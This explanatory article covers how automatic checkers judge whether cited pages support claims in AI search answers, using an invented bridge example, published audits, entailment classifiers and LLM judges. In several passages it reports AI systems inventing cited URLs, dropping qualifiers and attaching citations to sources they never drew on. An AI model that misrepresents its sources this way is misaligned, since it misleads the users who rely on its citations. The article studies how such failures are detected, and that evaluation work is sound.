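# Automatic Checking of Citations in AI Search Answers

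## What it means for a source to support an answer

Search engines used to answer questions with a list of web pages, but many now answer in prose. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, writes a few paragraphs from pages the search found, and the system links to some of those pages as evidence. More than a billion people use AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Google's search results, according to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Perplexity offer similar answers.

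A text like this is a search-backed answer. Each marker that links a statement to a page is a citation, and the page's content is the source. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verified Misguidance* that people treat the links as evidence and rarely open them to check. This is why people build attribution checkers, which are programs that take a claim from the answer (one checkable factual assertion), read the source, and return a verdict on whether the source supports the claim. "Support" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, and the way the links are added helps show why.

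### How an answer gets its links

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, describes the process in the documentation for its Web Search tool. The model first determines whether a request needs current information. If so, it sends one or more queries to an index of web pages and receives a title, an address and a snippet of text for each result. If the first results are inadequate, the model can reword the query and search again. It then writes an answer from the results and adds citations. Other companies' systems differ in the details. Google's models may split one question into several related searches that run at the same time, which Google calls "query fan-out" in its guide for website owners. OpenAI's reasoning models can open a page and search inside it.

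Seo and colleagues note that each step can fail independently of the others. The query can fail, for example, when someone asks whether a drug is safe for children and the model searches for the drug's side effects in general. The pages it finds may be accurate, but they won't settle the question.

Retrieval is the next weak point, because the best page may never reach the model. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) classifies the reasons why some pages go uncited while competing pages are cited. It attributes 23.6 percent of its cases to technical failure, meaning that the system could not fetch the page or extract readable text from it. Other pages load but are out of date or lack the specific information the question called for. For unusual questions, the web may hold very little good material, which Google calls a "data void". The model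 then writes from whatever is left, which may include the wrong kind of source for the subject.

A model can also introduce errors when it writes the answer. Google acknowledges that its AI Mode "may misinterpret web content or miss context". Seo and colleagues describe cases in which the claim does appear on the page, but the answer drops a critical qualifier, reverses the direction of a finding, or puts the claim in a context that changes its meaning. A model can also add something from its training data that none of the retrieved pages contain. AWS states that its tool tells the user when the results do not support an answer and does not fill the gap from training data, but this describes intended behavior, not measured performance.

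The last step is attaching the links, which developers do in two ways. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia et al., 2025) distinguishes models that produce the answer and its citations in one pass from systems that draft the answer first and then add or verify citations. It found that retrieval quality mattered most for both. Some products may combine the two. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, its models identify more supporting pages while generating the response, so a link may lead to a page that played no part in the opening sentences. With any method, the system can put a marker on the wrong sentence, choose the wrong page, or produce a URL that doesn't work.

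Some links in an answer are not citations. When a developer turns off inline citations in xAI's tool, the output can still include a list of sources the search encountered, but the sources are not linked to specific passages. To check a sentence, a reader must first guess which source goes with it.

### The test for support

The standard definition comes from Rashkin and colleagues, who called their test "attributable to identified sources" (AIS). Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) applied it to four commercial search tools in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. The pages cited for a statement, taken together, fully support it if a generic hearer who knows the question and the rest of the answer would affirm "According to these pages, [statement]".

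The words "according to" mean that a checker judges a sentence by what a reader would learn from the page, whether or not the page is right. The definition mentions context because sentences in an answer can depend on each other. For example, a checker cannot judge "It opened in 1931" without knowing what "it" is.

In this invented example, someone asks an AI search tool about the fictional Harrow Bridge and gets a four-sentence answer with links to four pages.

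| Sentence in the answer | Pages cited | What is on those pages |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "It opened in 1931." | 1 and 2 | Page 1 has the date 1931. Page 2 has nothing about the opening. |
| 2. "It is 412 metres long and carries road and rail traffic." | 3 and 4 | Page 3 has only the length. Page 4 has only the traffic. |
| 3. "It was the longest bridge in the country when it opened." | 1 | Page 1 has "one of the longest". |
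| 4. "About 9,000 vehicles cross it each day." | none | |

Two more facts complete the example. The bridge really opened in 1932, and about 9,000 vehicles really do cross it each day.

Sentence 1 passes the test for support, because anyone who reads page 1 would agree that, according to page 1, the Harrow Bridge opened in 1931. The claim is still false, because page 1 has the year wrong and the answer repeats the error. Sentence 4 is true but unsupported, because the answer cites no source for it. Calling a claim unsupported means only that its cited sources contradict it or do not state it, or that it has no cited sources.

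Liu and colleagues grade each citation on a three-level scale. A page gives full support if it backs everything in the statement, partial support if it backs some of the statement while the rest is missing or contradicted, and no support if it backs none of it. Sentence 2 shows why the middle grade is needed. Pages 3 and 4 each support only part of the sentence, one giving the length and the other the traffic, but together they support it fully. Liu and colleagues had their annotators judge the cited pages jointly as well as singly, so that a system would not lose marks for drawing on more than one page. They needed both judgments for their two scores, citation recall (how many statements have full support) and citation precision (how many citations support their statements).

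"No support" covers both sources that don't address a claim and sources that contradict it. Page 2 doesn't mention the opening, but if it had dated the opening to 1932, it would have contradicted sentence 1. Some researchers separate the two cases because a source's silence gives the reader no reason to think the claim is false, whereas a contradiction means that the page or the answer is wrong. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig, 2026) mentions an existing scheme with the labels "attributable", "extrapolatory" and "contradictory", which correspond to support, silence and contradiction.

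Sentence 3 is harder to classify. Read strictly, page 1 leaves open whether the bridge was the longest in the country, since the longest bridge is also one of the longest. But most people would take "one of the longest" as a hint that some other bridge was longer, because a writer who knew that this one held the record would have said so. The philosopher Paul Grice called such hints conversational implicatures, and Sarkar and colleagues suggest his work as one starting point for classifying cases like this. On either reading, no careful person would affirm "according to page 1, it was the longest", so page 1 does not support the sentence.

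The test relies on the judgment of ordinary readers, who fill in gaps without noticing. Sarkar and colleagues gave four commercial systems a passage from an invented company's quarterly report and asked for the company's revenue. All four gave plausibly grounded answers, but one wrote "revenue" where the report had "total revenue", which assumes that the person asking meant the same thing by both. In their other example, "The cat sat on the mat" implies that an animal sat on the mat, provided the reader knows that cats are animals. Hardly anyone would object to that step, but many would object if a system concluded from the quarterly report that the company was "doing well", because the standard for doing well has to come from outside the report.

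Sarkar and colleagues want to replace the yes-or-no verdict with a set of named relations, including direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, and deduction that depends on an added assumption. This distinction is useful because a quotation and a chain of inference need different amounts of scrutiny. But they admit that people may not be able to apply such detailed categories consistently. A checker is hard to test when its human graders disagree, and people can at least apply the yes-or-no verdict, though it is less precise.

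### Four questions that people run together

When somebody remarks that an AI tool "got its citation wrong", they could mean any of four things.

A citation may fail to support an answer because its link is dead or was never real. This is the easiest failure to check by machine. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, sent a request to every address that ten systems had cited in response to a set of research questions. When an address failed, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old copies of web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had once existed and later vanished. If it had none, they classed the address as invented. Between 3 and 13 percent of the addresses, depending on the system, fell into the invented group. These figures describe systems from 2025 or earlier,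 which newer models have since replaced. Rao and colleagues call the figures lower bounds, but they could also be too high, because a real page that the archive never captured would count as invented.

They might mean that the page exists but does not support the claim. Attribution checkers test for this support, which is the criterion in AIS (Attributable to Identified Sources). For example, the link to page 2 in the Harrow Bridge answer works, but the page does not support the claim it is cited for.

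A claim can also be incorrect, meaning false regardless of what its sources contain. A sound citation does not rule this out, because the cited document may itself contain false information, as Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) explain in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. Documents can also become outdated. In *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?*, Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2023) give the example of an answer that names Barack Obama as the current president of the United States. Many documents would support that answer, but it has been false since January 2017.

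The fourth possibility is that the model never used the page. Wallat and colleagues imagine a system that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have known it from training and then found a document that agreed. The text would be the same either way, so researchers have to alter the pages and see how the output changes. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that copying four words of an answer into an unrelated passage sometimes moved the citation to that passage.

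Researchers disagree about how much the fourth question matters. Shaier and colleagues want citations to let people verify the output, so they accept citations to sources that did not produce it. Wallat and colleagues argue that such citations lead people to trust the system more than it deserves. Shaier and colleagues seem to be right when a reader is checking a single claim and only needs the page to support it, but the objection has more force when a reader is deciding how far to rely on the system in future.

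Researchers' inconsistent terms add to the confusion. Wallat and colleagues use "citation correctness" to mean that the page supports the claim, and reserve "citation faithfulness" for cases where the page also influenced what the model wrote. Other researchers use "faithfulness" for support alone. "Correct" is best kept for claims that are true.

### Why a named page makes checking easier

Readers care about whether a claim is true, and a supported claim can be false. The main reason to check support anyway is that it takes much less work. To check sentence 1 against page 1, a person has to find one date on one page and needs no knowledge of bridges. To discover that the bridge opened in 1932, the same person would have to find other records, notice that they disagree with page 1, and decide which to believe, with no obvious point at which to stop looking.

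Sentence 4 has no citation. Its figure of 9,000 vehicles is true, but a reader who doubts it has no clue as to who counted the traffic or when. The main argument Shaier and colleagues make for citations is that people often cannot verify a text without knowing where it came from. Liu and colleagues argue that every statement about the outside world should have a source, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They took the idea of verifiability from Wikipedia, whose rules require an article's sources to fully support its statements.

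The advantage shrinks in some cases. Wallat and colleagues point to law and medicine, where the documents are complex enough that judging what they support takes a nuanced understanding. Evidence spread across several pages also takes longer to put together, and sentence 2 is a small example of this. A negative verdict usually takes more work than a positive one. A person who finds "1931" on page 1 can stop reading there, but has to read all of page 2 to report that it has nothing about the opening.

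## Collecting the sources and splitting the answer into claims

Before a program can compare a sentence with a page, someone has to collect both and decide which sentence goes with which page. Mistakes at this stage show up later as claims that seem to lack support, and they are hard to tell apart from real failures of the AI tool.

### Saving the answer and its links

A company that runs its own search tool can save the answers as it produces them, but an outsider has to copy them from the screen. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and captured the 7,583 AI Overviews that appeared. Their program opened a fresh browser for each search so that earlier searches could not influence the result. Google keeps changing the code of its results page, so the program looked for the AI Overview icon and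 label instead of a fixed position in the code. It then clicked "Show more" to get the full text of long summaries, which Google shortens by default.

The program also saved the titles and addresses of the cited pages, along with any text fragments, which are pieces of text at the end of a link that make the browser jump to a particular passage. These show which part of a long page Google meant to cite.

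Research reports often come in Markdown, a plain-text format in which a few symbols mark headings, lists and links. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, built a parser that extracts the citations from such reports without using a language model. It works in four stages:

1. It standardizes line endings and spaces.
2. It deletes blocks of computer code, because brackets in code can look like citations.
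3. It builds a tree of the document's parts (an "abstract syntax tree"), in which a paragraph branches into its text and its links. It then goes through the tree and collects everything in the form of a citation, including numbers in square brackets, footnote markers, links attached to words, and bare addresses. A range such as 1–3 becomes three citations.
4. It puts the addresses into a standard form and merges duplicates, so the checker needs to download each page only once.

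Because the parser follows fixed rules, it gives the same result every time and cannot invent a link, but it finds only the citation formats those rules cover. Onweller and colleagues instructed their models to use a set citation format, but three open-weight models produced valid citations for only 17 to 40 percent of the questions. If an evaluator leaves out the other answers, the model looks better than it is.

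### Fetching the pages

The checker then requests each address, and a request can fail in several ways. Error code 404 means that the server has no page at that address, and 403 means that the server refuses access, perhaps because of a paywall or because it has detected that the visitor is a program. Sometimes no reply arrives. Onweller and colleagues give a link 1 point if its page loads and 0 points in all of these cases. This rule is easy to apply, but it groups a newspaper article that any subscriber could open with an address that the model made up. The archive lookup that Rao and colleagues used can distinguish invented addresses from vanished pages, but it was not designed to show whether a page that blocks programs would open for a person.

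After a page loads, it still needs cleaning. Xu and colleagues used software to isolate the main article and remove menus, headers and footers, then converted the result to plain text. They used a separate converter for PDF files. When a page failed the first time, they tried again with an ordinary browser window and a logged-in profile. They failed to get text from fewer than 1 percent of the pages they attempted. If the cleaning software removes a table or fact box as decoration, the checker will report that the page lacks any claim found only there.

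The pages they did not try to download were a bigger problem. Social media sites often require a login and block automated visitors, so Xu and colleagues left out Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, YouTube and five other platforms. About 14 percent of the links in the overviews went to social and video platforms of this kind. A claim that rests on a YouTube video therefore looks unsupported, whatever the video contains. Of the claims marked as contradicted or missing, 60 percent came from overviews with at least one such link. If the unread pages supported all of these claims, the share of unsupported claims in the audit would fall from 11.0 percent to about 5.3 percent. That assumption is very generous to Google, but the decision about what to download could account for up to half of the unsupported claims.

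Paywalls affected only 262 pages. For these, the researchers kept the visible part, usually the headline and first paragraphs, because the facts in an overview often come from the opening of an article. A claim taken from the part behind the paywall would count as unsupported.

Pages also change after the AI tool has written its answer. In the audit's Climate category, the sources supported only 48 percent of the claims, compared with 89 percent overall. Most of these overviews answered questions such as "weather today". Google gave the temperature at the time of the search, but the crawler often reached the weather page hours or days later, when it showed different numbers. Xu and colleagues also think Google took these figures from its own weather data rather than from the text of the cited pages. Questions about school closings caused a similar problem, and leaving them out raised the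 supported share in Jobs & Education from 77 to 88 percent.

One way around this is to keep the material that the AI system received while it was working. Eswaran, Golev and colleagues (2026), in *CryptoAnalystBench*, did this for questions about cryptocurrency, where a price can be out of date within hours. They ran the system themselves, recorded what its search and data tools returned, and compared each claim with those records. Later changes to a page don't affect this check, and neither do paywalls. But an outside auditor of Google doesn't have these records. A reader who clicks on a link also sees the page as it is now, which may differ from what the system received.

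The records may also contain less than the page, because a search tool such as AWS's gives the model only a snippet of each page's text. A checker that reads the whole page may pass a claim because of a paragraph the model never received, even though the model must have got the claim from somewhere else. The whole page is the right text to check if the question is whether a reader of the page would accept the claim, but the snippet is more useful for finding out whether the model drew on the source.

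Xu and colleagues used the full text of each page and added the text fragments as a hint about where to look. Others shorten the pages to save time and money. When Onweller and colleagues tested whether a page was on the same topic as a claim, they cut the page to 5,000 characters, or about 800 words. That is usually enough to recognize a topic, but a fact check may need the text that was cut. For example, if the Harrow Bridge page gave the date 1931 only in its last paragraph, after the cut, sentence 1 would fail the check.

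### Looking up a reference that has no link

Some reports cite a work by author, title and year without a web address, so the checker has to look it up in an index. A common choice is CrossRef, a registry of scholarly publications and their DOIs (permanent document identifiers).

Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, look up each reference in two ways. If it has a DOI, they retrieve the title CrossRef lists for it and compare that with the title in the reference. They also search for the reference's title and compare it with the top ten results. They count the reference as real if either comparison gives a similarity of at least 0.9. They ignore authors, years and journals because these often differ between a paper's preprint and published version.

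There are several ways to measure how similar two titles are. Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *CITECHECK*, use a formula that amounts to this:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer title)

The number of edits is the smallest number of characters that one must add, delete or replace to turn one title into the other, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. Suppose a real book is called *The Harrow Bridge: Its Design and Construction*, which has 45 characters without the colon. A reference that misspells "Harrow" as "Harlow" needs one edit and scores 0.98, so it passes, as it should. But a reference to a nonexistent book called *The Harlow Bridge*, with the same subtitle, would also pass. A reference that leaves out the subtitle needs 28 edits and scores 0.38, so a real book looks invented.

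Abu Ahmad and colleagues tested their procedure by hand on 115 references. It was right about 104 of them, accepted 8 that did not exist, and rejected 3 real ones. The lookup depends on software first splitting each reference into author, title and so on, which it did correctly for 87 percent of the references.

When most references are real, even a small rate of wrong rejections produces many false alarms. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked 2.2 million references in published papers on AI and computer security, using the same threshold of 0.9. Their software flagged 2,530 references. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month searching for these by hand and found that 1,301 were valid, 490 pointed to websites, blogs or code repositories, and 739 were invalid. A failed lookup is therefore a reason to check a reference by hand, but it doesn't prove that the work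 is invented. The method is also of limited use for AI search, because many of the cited pages are ordinary websites that a scholarly index does not list.

A working link doesn't prove that a reference is real either, because a made-up reference can include the link to a real but unrelated paper. Khajavi and colleagues therefore first look for the closest real publication in the scholarly indexes CrossRef, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and can fall back on a general web search. A language model then compares the reference with the search results and gives it a score from 0 to 10. They use the score to class the reference as exact, as having minor errors (such as a wrong year), or as having no real match.

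They tested this on 792 physics references, many of which they had deliberately corrupted. The system put 88.9 percent in the right group. It was very good at recognizing invented works and had more trouble telling minor errors from harmless differences in formatting. Language models that judged the same references without search or worked examples were right 56 to 70 percent of the time.

### Deciding which sentences a marker covers

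Suppose an answer contains two sentences followed by one citation marker. Many people write this way and mean the source to cover both sentences, but nothing in the text shows this. A checker needs a rule for which sentences a marker covers, and there are at least three to choose from.

Under the strictest interpretation, a marker covers only the sentence it is attached to, so the first sentence has no citation even if the page fully supports it.

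Onweller and colleagues treat a marker at the end of a passage as also covering any earlier sentences in that passage that have no marker of their own. If the citation was meant only for the last sentence, this rule adds citations that weren't in the answer, and the checker may mark them as wrong if the page doesn't support the earlier sentences.

Xu and colleagues avoided the question in their AI Overviews audit by comparing every claim with all the pages that the overview cites. This is the most lenient of the three approaches, because a claim passes if any of those pages supports it, but it cannot detect a link in the wrong place. If the Harrow Bridge answer had cited page 3 for the opening date and page 1 for the length, a reader who clicked on either link would not have found the fact it was cited for, but the checker would have reported no problem.

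Sentence 4, about the 9,000 vehicles, would fail under any of these rules, because no later citation marker could apply to it and none of the four pages gives a daily count.

Support is defined by what a reader would accept, so it seems reasonable to choose the rule that matches how readers understand a product's citation markers. A small number after each sentence suggests the strict rule, while a row of links below a paragraph suggests that the links apply to the whole paragraph. Studies that use different rules can report different rates for the same answers.

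### Splitting the answer into claims

Onweller and colleagues split reports into sentences and check each sentence against each of its pages separately. Pages 3 and 4 support sentence 2 of the Harrow Bridge answer only together, so both fail a strict check done one page at a time.

The usual solution is to break the sentence into atomic claims, each of which asserts a single fact. In the AI Overviews audit, Xu and colleagues used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, for this step. They instructed it to split compound sentences, replace pronouns with full names, drop headings, and remove repeated facts. Replacing the pronoun in "It opened in 1931" lets the checker judge the claim without the rest of the answer.

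Rewriting can go wrong in ways that are easy to overlook. If the model shortened sentence 3 to "The Harrow Bridge was the longest bridge in the country", it would drop the words "when it opened", and the new claim would be harder to support than the original. Done properly, the split looks like this:

| Atomic claim | From sentence | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931. | 1 | Yes, by page 1 |
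| The Harrow Bridge is 412 metres long. | 2 | Yes, by page 3 |
| The Harrow Bridge carries road and rail traffic. | 2 | Yes, by page 4 |
| The Harrow Bridge was the longest bridge in the country when it opened. | 3 | No |
| About 9,000 vehicles cross the Harrow Bridge each day. | 4 | No |

The sources support 2 of the answer's 4 sentences (50 percent) but 3 of its 5 atomic claims (60 percent). A stricter splitter might treat road traffic and rail traffic as separate facts, which would give 4 out of 6 (67 percent) for the same answer and sources. Comparing two AI tools' scores therefore makes little sense unless the same splitter has processed both tools' answers.

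### Which statements need evidence

Some sentences in an answer, such as an offer to provide more detail, are not worth checking. For the rest, the simplest policy is to require a source for every statement about the outside world, as Liu and colleagues do. Others check only the claims that seem important enough, but people disagree about which ones those are. Abu Ahmad and colleagues gave 958 claims from AI-written paragraphs on academic topics to pairs of annotators with degrees in the relevant fields, and asked whether each claim was worth checking scientifically. The annotators agreed on 77 percent of the claims, but much of that agreement could be due to chance, since most claims got the same label. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.43 in physics and mathematics and 0.17 in the arts and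 humanities.

Calculated figures raise another problem. An answer might say that a price rose by 8 percent when its sources give only the two prices. Eswaran and colleagues therefore separate "exact" claims, which the retrieved material states directly, from "derived" claims, which follow from it by simple reasoning. A checker without a category for derived claims must either do the arithmetic or reject such claims.

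They also measured how many claims came with a citation and found between 87 and 97 percent, depending on the model. They call this "citation preciseness", which is easy to confuse with citation precision. Citation preciseness counts whether a claim has a link, regardless of what the linked page contains.

### What the splitter misses

Xu and colleagues tested their splitter on 100 randomly chosen overviews. Two graduate students, one of them the study's first author, went through all 1,379 claims the model had extracted and looked for facts it had left out. They judged 24 of the claims to be faulty. Twelve did not make sense on their own, eight were about a source rather than the world, and four contained more than one fact. None of them added anything that was not in the overview.

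The students also found 273 facts that the model had missed, spread across 62 of the 100 overviews. Of the claims the model extracted, 98.3 percent were sound (precision), and it extracted 83.2 percent of the facts (recall).

The researchers' worked example has a gap of this kind. The overview lists four television channels that will broadcast the 2026 NFL Draft, where American football teams pick new players. The extracted claims cover ABC, NFL Network and ESPN Deportes but leave out ESPN. Some of the claims also overlap, since one is that the first round begins on Thursday night and another is that it begins on Thursday, April 23, at 8 p.m. A source that supports the second claim also supports the first, so the answer gets credit twice for nearly the same fact.

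A fact that the splitter misses is never checked, so it isn't counted in the final rate. The rate can rise or fall depending on which facts are missed. If the splitter missed the unsupported figure of 9,000 vehicles in the Harrow Bridge answer, the supported share would rise from 3 out of 5 to 3 out of 4. If it missed the supported opening date instead, the share would fall to 2 out of 4.

If we assume that the splitter missed 17 percent of the facts throughout, the same reasoning gives a rough range for the whole audit. The audit found that 11.0 percent of the extracted claims were unsupported. The true share of unsupported facts would be about 9 percent if the sources supported every missed fact, and about 26 percent if they supported none. Both extremes are unlikely. If the missed facts were unsupported twice as often as the extracted ones, the share would be about 13 percent, which is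 not far from the published figure.

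## Deciding whether a source supports a claim

The checker compares a claim, such as "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931", with text from the cited pages and returns a verdict. The first automatic checkers were classifiers trained on pairs of short texts. Researchers later trained small models to compare a claim with a whole document. Many recent studies use a general-purpose language model as the checker, and a model used this way is called an LLM judge.

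### Entailment classifiers

One text entails another if a reader who accepts the first would conclude that the second is true. The first text is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. In citation checking, the premise comes from the cited page and the hypothesis is the claim. A classifier learns from a large set of such pairs that people have labeled as entailment, contradiction or neutral, where neutral means that the premise doesn't settle the matter. To check a claim:

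1. The program joins a passage from the page and the claim into one input.
2. The classifier returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how strongly the passage entails the claim.
3. The program compares the score with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a score of 0.93 means "supported" and a score of 0.08 means "unsupported".

Reducing three classes to two verdicts gives a claim the source contradicts the same verdict as one the source doesn't address. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) did this because contradictions were rare in its data. They are more common in some AI search answers. In the AI Overviews audit by Xu and colleagues, direct contradictions made up about a quarter of the unsupported claims.

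Many earlier researchers chose a separate threshold for each dataset, which requires labeled examples from that dataset. Tang and colleagues used the midpoint of the score range for every dataset, because they wanted a checker that would work on new kinds of text without further tuning. They also observe that most checkers return scores near the two ends of the range, so small changes to the threshold have little effect. But such scores don't help much in picking out borderline claims for a person to review.

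A web page is usually much longer than the premises these classifiers were trained on. The common solution is to cut the page into passages, score the claim against each one, and keep the highest score. SummaC, a 2022 method, cuts documents down to single sentences. The reasoning is that one good passage is enough to support a claim, but this approach can fail in several ways.

A passage can lose its context when the program scores it separately. For example, if page 1 names the Harrow Bridge in its first paragraph and has "It opened in 1931" in its third, nothing in the third paragraph connects "it" with the bridge. The evidence may also be split between two passages that support the claim only together.

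Long pages also give an unsupported claim more chances to pass. Suppose a classifier wrongly accepts a claim on 2 percent of the passages that don't support it. If the errors are independent, the chance that it accepts the claim on at least one of 20 such passages is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. Errors on the same page are probably correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but the risk still grows with page length.

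Using only the highest passage score misses disagreement between passages. If one passage dates the opening to 1931 and another to 1932, a claim that gives 1931 passes because the first passage supports it.

Researchers began using these classifiers to check citations in 2022 and 2023. TRUE compared automatic methods for judging whether generated text is consistent with its source. The TRUE researchers also released an entailment classifier with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), trained on about 1.7 million pairs. AutoAIS, from researchers at Google, replaced the human judges in the AIS test with an entailment classifier. ALCE, a benchmark for answers with citations, then used the TRUE classifier and joined all the passages cited for a statement into one premise. The second sentence of the Harrow Bridge answer can pass this check because the joined premise contains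 both the length from page 3 and the traffic from page 4. Joining was practical because ALCE's passages were only about 100 words long. Several full web pages would make a premise far too long for these classifiers.

### Small models trained on manufactured errors

Tang and colleagues argue that the usual entailment datasets don't prepare a model to check text written by language models. A generated sentence often contains several facts, and the evidence for one fact may be spread over several sentences of the source.

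In one example, according to a summary of a broadcast discussion, airlines blame both weather and labor problems, and experts disagree. The expert in the transcript accepts the weather excuse but rejects the labor one. Most of the summary is right, so the error is easy to miss unless the checker considers each fact separately.

Finding and labeling thousands of real errors like this is slow, so Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 manufacture them. Their first method starts with a claim and builds documents around it. Here is how it would work for the invented claim "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931 and carries road and rail traffic":

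1. A model splits the claim into its two facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the opening date, these could be "The Harrow Bridge opened two years after the town hall" and "The town hall opened in 1929".
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all of these sentences in its own words, without stating the conclusion. The document and the claim form a "supported" example.
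4. GPT-4 writes another document that leaves out one of the sentences, such as the one with the town hall's date. After a further check that the remaining information doesn't support the fact, this document and the claim form an "unsupported" example.
5. The program pairs the second document with smaller claims. It still supports "The Harrow Bridge carries road and rail traffic", so this pair is another "supported" example.

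A model can't do well on these examples just by recognizing that a claim and a document are about the same bridge, because the same document supports one claim but not a very similar one.

The second method starts with documents written by people, so that the training text looks more like real sources. The program cuts each document into three parts, and GPT-4 summarizes each part in one sentence. The program then deletes one sentence at a time from a part and checks which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. It also compares each summary with the other two parts of the document. Writers often repeat important information, so another part may support some of the facts but not others.

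The two methods produced about 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 pairs from an existing entailment dataset, choosing pairs that earlier models got wrong, and trained several small models. The best of these, MiniCheck-FT5, has 770 million parameters. Like an entailment classifier, it returns a score and uses a threshold of 0.5.

The labels in this data depend partly on GPT-4, so some of its mistakes probably ended up in the training set. The documents are also short, averaging under 200 words, so developers of a web checker still need to split pages into shorter passages or accept that the model will receive much longer inputs than it was trained on.

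MiniCheck gives a verdict without a reason. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a user can't see which part of a claim failed, and suggest splitting the claim to find out. *ThinknCheck* (2026) instead trains a one-billion-parameter model to write out its reasoning before the verdict. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reasoning in the paper's 24,100 examples. The researchers kept only the examples where GPT-4o-mini's verdict matched the existing label, discarding the roughly 21 percent where it didn't. This filter prevents the model from learning to argue for a verdict it should reject, but the discarded examples probably include many of the hardest cases and some labeling mistakes.

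### Asking a language model

A general language model can judge whether a source supports a claim without special training. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) notes that researchers who use these models as verifiers mostly give them instructions with no examples ("zero-shot") or a few ("few-shot"). The prompt therefore provides much of the guidance that a classifier gets from training data.

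The prompt in the AI Overviews audit contains:

- an explanation of the task and definitions of five labels;
- an invented example for each label, with a short reason for the verdict;
- a numbered list of the claims;
- the text fragments that Google attached to its links;
- the full text of every cited page that the researchers could collect, numbered R1, R2 and so on.

For each claim, the judge must return a label, a confidence score from 0 to 1, the numbers of the relevant pages, the key phrases it relied on, and a brief explanation. Xu and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to 0 so that repeated runs would vary less.

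One rule in the prompt requires the judge to label claims with swapped values as incorrect. For example, a page might list the Harrow Bridge as 412 metres long and the Dunmore Bridge as 352 metres long. If an answer reverses the two lengths, a checker that only looks for matching words will miss the error, because both names and both numbers appear on the page.

The quoted evidence lets a person check a verdict without rereading the page. A program could also search the page for the quotation and reject any verdict that rests on invented text. An exact search wouldn't work with the audit's output, though, because the prompt lets the judge "quote or closely paraphrase" its evidence. The explanation is less useful for understanding how the judge reached its verdict. Sarkar and colleagues cite research showing that a model's account of its own reasoning doesn't reflect the mechanism that produced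 the output.

A developer can also use a binary score. Onweller and colleagues have their judge give each pair of claim and page a 1 if the page supports the claim's facts or is consistent with them, and a 0 if the page contradicts them, lacks them, or leaves the matter uncertain. They adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand.

LLM judges can be expensive when there are many claims. In 2024, Tang and colleagues ran about 13,000 claims through several checkers. GPT-4 cost $107, or about 0.8 cents per claim, while MiniCheck-FT5 cost 24 cents in total. They also cite a study that split biographies of 110 to 150 words into 26 to 41 facts each and compared every fact with five documents, which takes 130 to 205 checks per biography. At GPT-4's average cost in their test, checking one such biography would cost $1.07 to $1.69. Prices and models have changed since then,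 but the number of checks is still the number of facts times the number of documents.

Putting many claims into one request reduces the number of requests and the amount of repeated reading. An AI Overview in the audit had about 13 claims on average and a median of 8 cited pages. Checking each claim against each page separately would take roughly 100 requests per overview, and the judge would read every page about 13 times. Xu and colleagues put all the claims and pages into a single request, but the judge then has to find the evidence for many claims in a much longer text.

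### What a label records

The five labels in the AI Overviews audit separate several ways in which a claim can pass or fail.

| Label | When it applies | Example from the audit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A page directly supports the claim. | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. A cited page reports this. | Supported |
| Vague | The pages support the claim only in broader or less precise terms. | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. The pages give the ending time for 2025 and the usual length of the show. | Supported |
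| Ambiguous | The pages disagree with each other. | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film. One page dates it to 2023 and another to 2024. | Unsupported |
| Incorrect | A page contradicts the claim. | Artemis II orbits the Moon. The pages describe a loop around the Moon without entering orbit. | Unsupported |
| Omitted | No page addresses the claim. | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026. The pages name other sellers. | Unsupported |

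"Vague" is the most debatable label. The ending time of the 2026 Oscars is a reasonable guess from the previous year's show, but a careful reader wouldn't affirm "according to these pages, the 2026 Oscars are scheduled to end around 10:30 p.m." The link is even weaker in the prompt's invented example, where a page that mentions "several hardware upgrades" to a phone counts as vague support for the claim that the phone has an improved camera. Both claims are unsupported by the AIS test. Vague claims made up 4.4 percent of the total, so counting them all as unsupported would raise the audit's unsupported share from 11.0 to 15.4 percent. That would be too harsh, since some are probably fair paraphrases.

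This matters for the third sentence of the Harrow Bridge answer, which has "the longest bridge in the country" where page 1 has "one of the longest". A judge following the audit's prompt could reasonably choose "vague", because page 1's wording is similar but weaker, and the claim would pass. It could also choose "incorrect", because "one of the longest" implies that the bridge isn't the longest. Onweller and colleagues' rule doesn't settle this either, since page 1 is consistent with the claim but leaves it uncertain. An entailment classifier should reject the claim if it detects the difference made by "one of".

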